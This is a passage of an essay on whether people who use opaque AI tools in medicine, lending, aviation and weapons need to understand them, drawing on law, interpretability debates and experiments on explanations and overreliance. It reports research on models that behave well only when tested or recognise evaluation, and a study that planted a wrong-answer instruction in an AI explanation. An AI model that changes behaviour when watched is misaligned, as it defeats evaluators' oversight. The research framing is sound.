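Landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, show that understanding how a tool works is not enough to control its effects. A soldier who lays a mine knows exactly how it works, but not who will step on it. The army would also have to control where the mine is, how long it stays active and who can enter the area.

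States have been discussing a draft text under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the draft would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. A separate clause covers predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to send the draft to their review conference in November, as a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027.

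The ICRC's position paper excludes software that only advises people on military decisions, so it gives weak support for banning an opaque hospital or lending tool whose output a person reviews.

Pilots need explanations they can use in flight. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguished the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that people operating the system need. Operators should get clear and relevant information, at a suitable level of detail, in time to judge whether an output is appropriate. For example, a crew about to land could use a warning that low sun is making the camera unreliable, but wouldn't have time to study an image showing which pixels influenced the output.

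EASA published more detailed proposals for comment in November 2025. The July 2026 law that delayed parts of the AI Act also amended the EU's civil aviation regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A manufacturer should therefore work from the amended regulation as well as the concept paper.

| Source | What operators must be able to do | Reading | If they cannot |
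|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Review the basis for a recommendation | Mostly weak | The software is a regulated device |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpret outputs, notice faults, override and stop | Weak | The supplier may not sell the high-risk system |
| ICRC | Sufficiently understand, predict or explain the weapon's functioning and effects | Elements of both | A treaty should ban the weapon |
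| EASA concept paper | Judge in time whether an output is appropriate | Weak | The system does not meet EASA's objectives |

### Models whose makers cannot follow them

A hospital or lender that uses a large language model can't rely on the developer to meet the strong requirement on its behalf, because developers can't follow the model's working either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to change that. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he discussed future systems that could act with a great deal of autonomy and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

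Amodei argued that developers can't reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour when they don't know what produces it. They can test how a model behaves, but a deceptive model might behave well during the test. He compared this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. His solution was mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to identify the concepts and calculations inside a neural network. He hoped that developers would eventually give each model a "brain scan" before release, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027.

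In an experiment Amodei described, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. But researchers using these tools still missed most of the concepts in the models. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

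Amodei's position differs from the operator argument in two ways. He wanted a model's developers, not the doctor or loan officer using it, to understand it. He also opposed making the scans compulsory then, because nobody could yet specify what a law should require. He expected companies to keep releasing models while the research caught up.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott answered Amodei a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that years of work had failed to provide insight into how models behave, and that the research rests on a flawed assumption. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a position between theirs and Amodei's. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he said that he did not expect any current approach, including interpretability, to give highly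 reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems, but he still supported interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had given up trying to understand whole models and was working on narrower safety problems. He pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when researchers were testing it. Before releasing the model, the researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse. Such a check can inform a release decision even if no one understands the whole model.

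It is still uncertain whether such checks make models safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". It also asks whether developers could detect deception or dangerous abilities just as well by other methods. A developer can therefore cite interpretability research as evidence for releasing a model, but would also need behavioural tests and other safeguards.

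### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London objected to demands for explainable medical AI by pointing out that doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain yet why lithium stabilises mood. London concluded that evidence of accuracy and reliability should matter more than an explanation of how a tool works.

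*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends using at least lower-risk tools that nobody can explain, provided that they pass rigorous performance tests and public authorities check their safety.

This is a good objection to the strong reading, but it supports the weak one. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows what dose to give, what level in the blood is dangerous, which other medicines raise that level, and that a coarse tremor can be a sign of poisoning. She also orders regular blood tests. If she knew none of this, a successful clinical trial wouldn't make it safe for her to prescribe the drug. A tool's operators need the equivalent knowledge, and it can go out of date faster than knowledge about a drug, because a model can become less accurate when a hospital changes how it records diagnoses.

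The article also answers a political objection from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks decisions by public institutions need reasons that citizens can assess. It replies that an institution can give public reasons for allowing a tool, such as its test results, without describing how the tool works. Such reasons may justify a hospital's decision to buy a tool, but they wouldn't help someone like Ana, who wants to know why the lender refused her, not why it trusts its software.

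### Testing instead of understanding

In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation tests, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. They didn't think reliability settles what a doctor should do for a particular patient.

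Outsiders can find serious problems in a model without interpreting its inner workings. In 2019, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They compared its scores with patients' health records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

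The finding is evidence against the strong reading, because the researchers didn't have to follow how the model calculated its scores. It also shows why the weak reading matters. A hospital that took the score for a measure of medical need had misunderstood the output, and testing how well the software predicted costs would not have corrected the mistake.

Average results can also hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes in a test on 5,000 patients with pneumonia, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 60 of those mistakes are among the 100 patients who also have asthma, the tool is wrong about 60 per cent of the patients with asthma. A tester would discover this only by looking at the results for those patients separately.

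Testing a tool on past cases sometimes fails to reveal a dangerous error. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the rule was accurate for past patients, but it would have been dangerous as a reason to send new ones home. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules. Testing on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed it, because those records would have contained the same pattern.

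This is the best evidence for something like the strong reading, but the developers were the ones who needed to follow the model. A doctor on a night shift might never have examined the rule. Developers who build a tool from records of past decisions have a good reason to prefer a readable model, at least while they look for patterns of this kind.

Testing can also miss rare errors. By the same arithmetic as the check of 300 letters, a tester needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a particular fault to conclude that it affects fewer than one in 10,000. Few hospitals or lenders could run such a test before using a tool, so most would have to watch for errors afterwards and have someone who could recognise them.

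### People are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to a higher standard than they hold people. A judge can't describe what happens in her brain when she sets bail. Other people accept reasons such as "he missed two earlier hearings", even though they can't verify that those reasons produced the decision. Zerilli and his colleagues thought AI should give similar reasons and that it was unfair to demand a detailed account of its workings.

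Nobody requires a loan officer to follow a surveyor's reasoning before she uses his valuation. But she knows what a valuation is, she can ask him whether he noticed a cracked wall, and she may have learned that he overvalues new flats. She also has some idea of the mistakes surveyors make. A model, however, may fail on a case that looks easy to her, and if five hundred branches use it, the same fault will be present in all of them.

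A language model can give reasons in everyday terms, as a person can, but those reasons may leave out what changed its answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. People's reasons can mislead too, so banks and courts also use second opinions, written records and appeals. These checks can work for a tool as well.

### Tools that act before anyone can check

Fast tools raise doubts about the first premise, that operators have to notice errors. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock within seconds if it detects a rhythm that could kill. The patient may be unconscious, and no doctor reviews the decision before the shock. If safe use always required an operator to notice errors in time, nobody could safely use an implanted defibrillator.

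People can still control the device before and after it acts. A cardiologist sets the heart rate at which it intervenes. If it delivers a shock, she can study the recording and change the settings. She mostly needs to know when to use the device and how to adjust it.

Ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles are used on similar terms. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at objects such as missiles and warships, mostly use them where there are no civilians, and almost always have a human supervisor who can intervene. These conditions reduce what the operator has to judge in the moment, though the ICRC doesn't think they remove every concern.

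The first premise therefore needs to be broader. An organisation can use a tool safely only if its operators notice errors in time or other safeguards keep the harm from unnoticed errors acceptably small. These safeguards might be limits on where the tool runs, an independent check, or a way to reverse the decision. If operators could not interpret the outputs, that would then be a strong reason not to use the tool unless the organisation could show that the other safeguards work.

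A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal, though sometimes only after the applicant has lost the flat she wanted to buy, while a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose. Technical analysis can't settle how much harm is acceptable, which is a question for the organisation, its regulator and the people at risk.

### Software that prescribes medicines

The limits of these safeguards matter most when software acts without an operator. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber, and Utah is running a pilot in which software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. In June, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, proposed three minimum conditions for safe prescribing by software:

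1. The software must estimate how confident it is in each decision, and pass the case to a clinician if its confidence is below a set threshold. The estimates must be calibrated, so that decisions made with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be right about 90 per cent of the time.
2. It must distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes the medical evidence doesn't clearly favour one treatment (aleatoric uncertainty). At other times, the software has seen too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty).
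3. It must keep a record of the reasoning behind each decision, so that people can review it and work out who was responsible if a patient comes to harm.

Calibration matters because no clinician reviews the decisions above the threshold before they take effect. Suppose the software handles 800 of 1,000 renewals alone, with an average confidence of 99.5 per cent. If its estimates are calibrated, about four of those decisions will be wrong. If it is right only 97 per cent of the time, about 24 will be wrong. An average can also be misleading for an unusual patient, so the software needs a separate way to recognise unfamiliar cases.

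LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them doctors. About 67 per cent said they would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation to a clinician. The clinicians also rated safety on a five-point scale, where the midpoint meant as safe as software that never escalates. They rated calibrated escalation at 3.71 and uncalibrated escalation at 2.06, so they thought an unreliable confidence threshold was less safe than none.

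The clinicians also wanted different information depending on why the software had passed them a case:

| Reason for passing on the case | Preferred to see competing options | Preferred the patient's data without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence doesn't favour one treatment | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The software has seen too few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

The first two conditions are a practical form of the weak reading. A clinician learns when not to rely on the software and why, without having to follow its calculations. The third condition could be less useful than it sounds if the record is only a language model's written reasoning. The record should at least include the patient data, the confidence estimate and the software version.

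The survey shows what these clinicians would accept, not what is safe. Most of them came from a single university hospital system. The researchers also tested the third condition only indirectly, by asking who would be responsible for a harmful prescription. In the scenarios where the software reported its confidence, a clinician had also reviewed the case and agreed with the prescription, so the researchers can't tell which of these differences made respondents hold the clinician more responsible.

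The clinicians also generally did not want software to prescribe by itself. Support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. It was 5 per cent or less for new prescriptions and high-risk renewals. One respondent wrote that "black boxes with no visible rationale should not be prescribing meds". LaRocco and colleagues accept that a system meeting their conditions would look more like supervised decision support than an autonomous prescriber, and see this as a reason to limit how much autonomy the law grants.

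### Questions for the deployer

An organisation that is considering a tool should answer these questions in writing, and someone who didn't choose the tool should review the answers.

1. **What does the output mean?** Write one sentence that gives the quantity, the period it covers and what it leaves out, such as "the predicted cost of this patient's care next year, not how ill she is". Ask several operators to explain an output in their own words. If they can't, the tool isn't ready for use.

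2. **Where has someone tested it?** Ask for results on cases like yours, broken down by the groups you serve, and run the tool on your own past cases. If the past decisions may have distorted the data, as they did for the pneumonia patients, ask the developers how they looked for such patterns.

3. **How will an operator know that a case is outside the tested range?** A warning on the screen, like the one suggested for applicants without a credit card, is better than a list in a manual.

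4. **What can the operator check independently?** She might compare two photographs, look at a payslip or ring the applicant. If the tool's output is the only evidence she has, she can't do much more than approve it.

5. **Does she have the time and authority to disagree?** Forty files in a seven-hour day leave ten and a half minutes for each, including the paperwork. Find out how often operators overrule the tool and what happens to them when they do.

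6. **What limits the harm if nobody notices an error?** Name the safeguard, the person responsible for it and how quickly it works. An appeal that takes six weeks is little use to someone who can't pay this month's rent.

7. **Who will watch the results, and what would make you stop?** Choose the figure in advance, such as an error rate for any group, and give one person the power to suspend the tool. Repeat the checks when the model or the data change.

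8. **Can the supplier provide what you need?** If it has built the tool on another company's model, ask which facts it can't obtain. Put the missing information and notice of any model changes into the contract, or choose another supplier.

If the organisation can't answer the first three questions, it should not use the tool for decisions that could seriously harm someone. If operators can't check the output independently, or don't have time to, the organisation needs a convincing answer to the sixth question. Operators need to be able to follow the model's working only if there is no other way to find an error that matters.

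## Measuring whether explanations help operators catch errors

Much of the case for interpretable tools rests on the idea that operators who see explanations will catch more of a tool's errors. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, explaining it to only some of them, and counting how many mistakes each group accepts. In the apartment experiments, the explanation was a visible formula. Other researchers have tried different kinds of explanation, and some have tested working doctors.

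### More agreement, same accuracy

Suppose a lender gives a loan officer 100 practice files whose correct decisions it already knows. The tool's advice is right for 80 files and wrong for 20. The officer would decide 75 correctly on her own. She works through one set with only the tool's advice and an equally hard set with advice and explanations.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
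| Right advice that she follows | 68 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong advice that she rejects | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agreement with the tool | 76% | 88% |
| Overreliance (wrong advice that she follows) | 40% | 70% |
| Underreliance (right advice that she rejects) | 15% | 7.5% |

With explanations, the operator agrees with the tool more often and catches half as many of its errors. Her accuracy stays the same because she also rejects good advice six fewer times. The lender would conclude that the explanations did nothing if it measured only accuracy, and might think they had worked if it measured only agreement or trust.

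For yes-or-no decisions, the measures fit together in one line:

Accuracy of officer and tool together = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

Here a is the tool's accuracy, u is underreliance and o is overreliance. If the tool were right 95 per cent of the time and the officer behaved as in the table, explanations would raise the joint accuracy from about 84 to 89 per cent, but she would catch only half as many errors as she would without them. An experiment with a very accurate tool can therefore make explanations look helpful when they have only made people more compliant.

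### Matching the AI to the people

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one of these studies, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either a set of highlighted influential words or phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

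On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent without explanations and 88 per cent with them, not a significant difference. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and to hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

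One possible reason for the harm appears in the logic questions, where the researchers had written a plausible argument for each wrong answer that the AI recommended. Participants had to resist the argument as well as the answer. A language model can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues added an argument for its second most likely answer. People then agreed with its uncertain advice less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

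### Hospital staff and a biased model

Loan officers and doctors know more about their work than online participants know about beer reviews, so they might use explanations better. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, which covers hospital medicine, each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each of three conditions was present: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

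Participants saw two cases without AI advice, to measure their normal accuracy, and six with it. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for instance, predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw no heat map.

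| Change from the normal accuracy of 73% | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered staff's diagnostic accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that loss. Most of the loss came from staff diagnosing illnesses that patients didn't have.

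The researchers had expected the heat maps to expose the bias, because the maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the illness. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, a doctor had to notice that the highlighted bone was irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model was using it as a sign of age, and discount the model's advice. An explanation such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is 84" might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one. The study was also an online survey, so participants were not treating real patients.

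Other medical studies have found that explanations bring small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when the researchers added a picture explaining it. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected about 60 per cent of infections with an AI's help, compared with 10 per cent using a standard clinical rule. They did about equally well whether they saw an explanation of the advice or only information about the AI's general performance.

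Evidence from healthcare is still limited. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) examined 82 user studies and noted that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations with users.

### Whether anyone reads the explanation

Explanations can only help people who read them, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found by accident that people often skip them. The researchers asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 per cent of the participants who saw that case missed it.

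Across the 283 people in the analysis, accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's suggestions, so they had not simply been careless. But the hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Operators who make the same mistake as a tool are therefore less likely to study the explanation that might reveal it.

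When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 73 per cent if it was wrong. The explanations therefore gave them almost no help in telling good advice from bad.

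### Explanations that people can check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found conditions in which explanations do help. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking.

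They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | The highlighted path reduced it in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
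| Path written out as "left, up, right" | Higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from having no explanation |
| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall | None among the 15 people who saw it |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Lower |

In the fifth study, people also put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

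The highlighted path worked because it let people check the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. Few explanations of real decisions allow this. A loan officer can learn from the scorecard's list of reasons that Ana's card use lowered her score, but not whether Ana would have repaid the loan. If the screen showed the 60 per cent figure beside the card statement it came from, the officer could at least spot an error in that figure in seconds.

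### A chart of the AI's bias

Explanations might also help operators make fairer decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 non-expert Americans to grant or deny parole. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

Accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, not a significant difference. The study could hardly have shown whether the chart helps people catch errors, because the researchers simulated both the advice and the charts and balanced them so that neither contained any information about who would reoffend. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 53 to 63 per cent, but the researchers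 could not explain why people's behaviour changed.

The main finding was that people treated Black and white candidates, and men and women, more equally with the chart than when they decided alone. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between the two groups being compared, ignoring its direction. But the number of decisions each participant made differed between conditions, and fewer decisions produce larger gaps by chance. The last column below shows the average gap for someone who is right 60 per cent of the time whatever the candidate's race.

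| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured race gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter. But chance alone would produce almost the same decline, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating it with equal numbers would show whether they did.

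### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either result.

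Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a lender might catch more errors by giving borderline files to its best officers than by adding explanations.

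*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update limited to generative AI, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This time, experiments with explanations showed significantly larger gains over people working alone than those without.

This comparison doesn't establish that explanations caused the gains, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The researchers call it exploratory, and they made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Explanations could also produce a larger gain over people alone by making people agree more with an AI that was better than they were. To find out whether people caught more errors, researchers would have to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

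### After the first few hundred cases

Most of these experiments lasted one session, whereas a loan officer may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They define three effects that a trial should separate:

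- The *immediate effect* is the difference that help makes the first time someone receives it.
- The *habituation effect* is the difference between having had help all along and receiving it for the first time now.
- The *skilling effect* appears when someone loses the help. It compares her decisions with those she would have made if she had never had it.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the total effect at a given time. Suppose explanations raise an officer's accuracy by 4 points on her first day. By her five-hundredth file she only skims them, which lowers her accuracy by 6 points, so she is now 2 points less accurate than she would be without them. Evaluators who ran only a one-day experiment would have recommended the explanations. If people instead need practice before an explanation becomes useful, a short trial might lead evaluators to reject one that works.

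Giving the same person help on some cases but not others can produce misleading results. If a lender showed explanations on a random half of each loan officer's files, what the officer learned from those files would affect how she handled the rest. Wang and Baiocchi instead recommend assigning people to groups that always get help, never get it, start getting it at different times, or stop getting it at different times. Results from the group that stops show whether officers have lost the ability to judge an application without the tool.

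### A trial with loan officers

Ana's lender could run such a trial over several months, giving explanations to only some officers. It can't rely only on real errors, because it seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It should therefore add practice files with known faults, such as someone else's late payment, and make sure these files can't affect a real applicant.

Practice files also save time. The lender needs about 90 errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of errors that officers catch. If the tool were wrong in one file in twenty, each group would have to review about 1,800 ordinary files to come across 90 errors. The lender will actually need more than 90, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

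Another group of loan officers could receive false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without saying they had been shuffled. If loan officers accept advice just as often with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanations probably isn't persuading them.

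The lender should report overreliance, underreliance and the time spent on each file for every group. An explanation that helps officers catch two more errors in a hundred files may not be worth having if it also leads them to reject ten more pieces of good advice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance by how likely they were to be incorrect. The model had learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored high.

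One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the Netherlands can qualify for the allowance, so being foreign was not in itself a sign of a false claim.

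*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry report published in December 2020, described how the authority often demanded back a full year's allowance when parents could not document a small part of their costs. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. The government resigned in January 2021.

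The model was only one way that families came under investigation. Investigators also pursued whole groups of families for using a childcare agency that the authority suspected of fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 such families, whose payments the authority had stopped.

| What went wrong | Could an explanation have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk | Possibly, if someone who saw it as a reason had objected |
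| Officials did not know what to look for in a file | Probably, if the explanation had named a fact they could check |
| Parents did not know which document was missing | Yes, but they needed an explanation of the decision, not of the score |
| Small gaps in the paperwork led to huge repayments | No |
| Investigators suspected every family at an agency | No, because these cases did not start with the model |

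An official who saw "not a Dutch national" at the top of a list of reasons might have recognised the discrimination, but hospital staff in Jabbour's study still followed biased advice after seeing heat maps that highlighted irrelevant bone. The data protection authority also found that the tax authority had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. Officials who already saw nationality as a warning sign could have taken the explanation as confirmation that the model was right.

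Knowing what to check might have made the harm worse in some cases. If the screen had shown an official that a €200 contribution was unpaid, she might have found the error faster and then demanded repayment of the whole year's allowance. The model would have correctly flagged an error in the application, but the repayment would still have been far out of proportion to it.

Officials also saw one family at a time, so even a faithful explanation of each score could not have shown them how the model treated foreign nationals overall. To see that, the authority needed to check a random sample of applications without looking at their scores, and then compare how often the model flagged Dutch and foreign applicants whose claims were correct.

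## What to provide when a lay explanation is not enough

Suppose the statements in Ana's letter are true, and applicants who read it can do all the tasks the lender set. She still can't tell from it whether the lender's rules are fair, whether other applicants get the same treatment, or whether anyone would notice if the rules were wrong. Better wording can't supply most of this information, so the lender has to provide more than the letter.

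### What a short letter leaves out

The number of different applicants that a tool can distinguish grows very quickly with the number of inputs. If each input has only three levels (low, medium and high), the total is:

Number of cases = 3 ^ number of inputs

Ana's four inputs give 81 cases, which a patient reader could read through in a table. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion, and reading them at one a second would take 110 years. A letter about the larger model has to leave out nearly everything, and readers tend to fill the gaps with guesses.

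Ana doesn't need billions of cases, though, only her own and a few close to it, such as herself with a lower card balance. A regular model is also much shorter than its list of cases, since one line of arithmetic produces all 81 of hers. The problem is therefore worst for irregular models, for which even a true explanation may reveal nothing certain about the next applicant. The 2026 NeurIPS talk *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* is about this limitation.

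This reply doesn't help someone who wants to know how the lender treats people in general. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed framework for managing explanations, points out that the usual methods explain one prediction at one moment. They don't track the quality of explanations across all of a system's decisions over time.

### Rules that nobody can make sense of

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people can know exactly what a rule is and still not see why it should exist. Suppose the lender found that people who type their names without capital letters repay less often, and deducted 6 points from their scores. The rule is simple enough that Ana could predict its effect, check whether it applied to her and avoid it next time. But she would not know what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan, so she could hardly argue that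 she was an exception.

*An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on the EU's rights to explanation, describes a similar mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. Legal explanations presuppose causes people can understand and reasons that justify the result. The paper argues that most modern machine learning systems can't meaningfully provide either.

Selbst and Barocas recommended that organisations document why they built a model as they did, so that others can question those choices. A lender could also drop any input it can't defend. For most consumer loans in the EU it may have to, because Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

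A rule that makes sense to people can still be bad. The 1928 parole model penalised "recent immigrants", which presumably seemed reasonable to the officials who used it.

### Explained but not justified

Ana's letter gives her card use as the main reason for the refusal but doesn't explain why card use is a good reason to refuse anyone. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that this justification is what the law should require from lenders. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company formally complies with its duty to be transparent while the consumer gets nothing she can use.

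His argument has three steps:

1. Explanation methods come from the needs of developers, who use them to find bugs and improve models.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on to protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw results of these methods nor a statement that the lender used AI gives them that knowledge.

He cites studies in which lawyers saw the output of programs such as LIME and SHAP and were unsure what to make of it. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, but the programs gave them text with some words highlighted. He also criticises a Dutch appeal court for requiring a company to disclose only the general weights of its factors. For example, income might carry half the weight across all cases even though credit history decided a particular applicant's case. The later ruling in C-203/22 makes disclosing only general weights harder to defend.

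Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). Judges, for instance, have to give reasons that others can examine, so a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should have the same obligation.

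In his account, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connects them in a logical argument. Both the consumer and the supervising authorities should be able to examine it. He supports this view with European guidelines on automated decisions, under which companies should explain why they consider certain data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision.

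For Ana, the lender might add this paragraph. The figures are invented.

> The law requires us to check that applicants are likely to repay. We count card use because people in our records who were using most of their limit missed payments more often. Of our earlier borrowers who scored between 20 and 30, 12 in 100 did not repay. We lend when we expect fewer than 5 in 100 not to repay.

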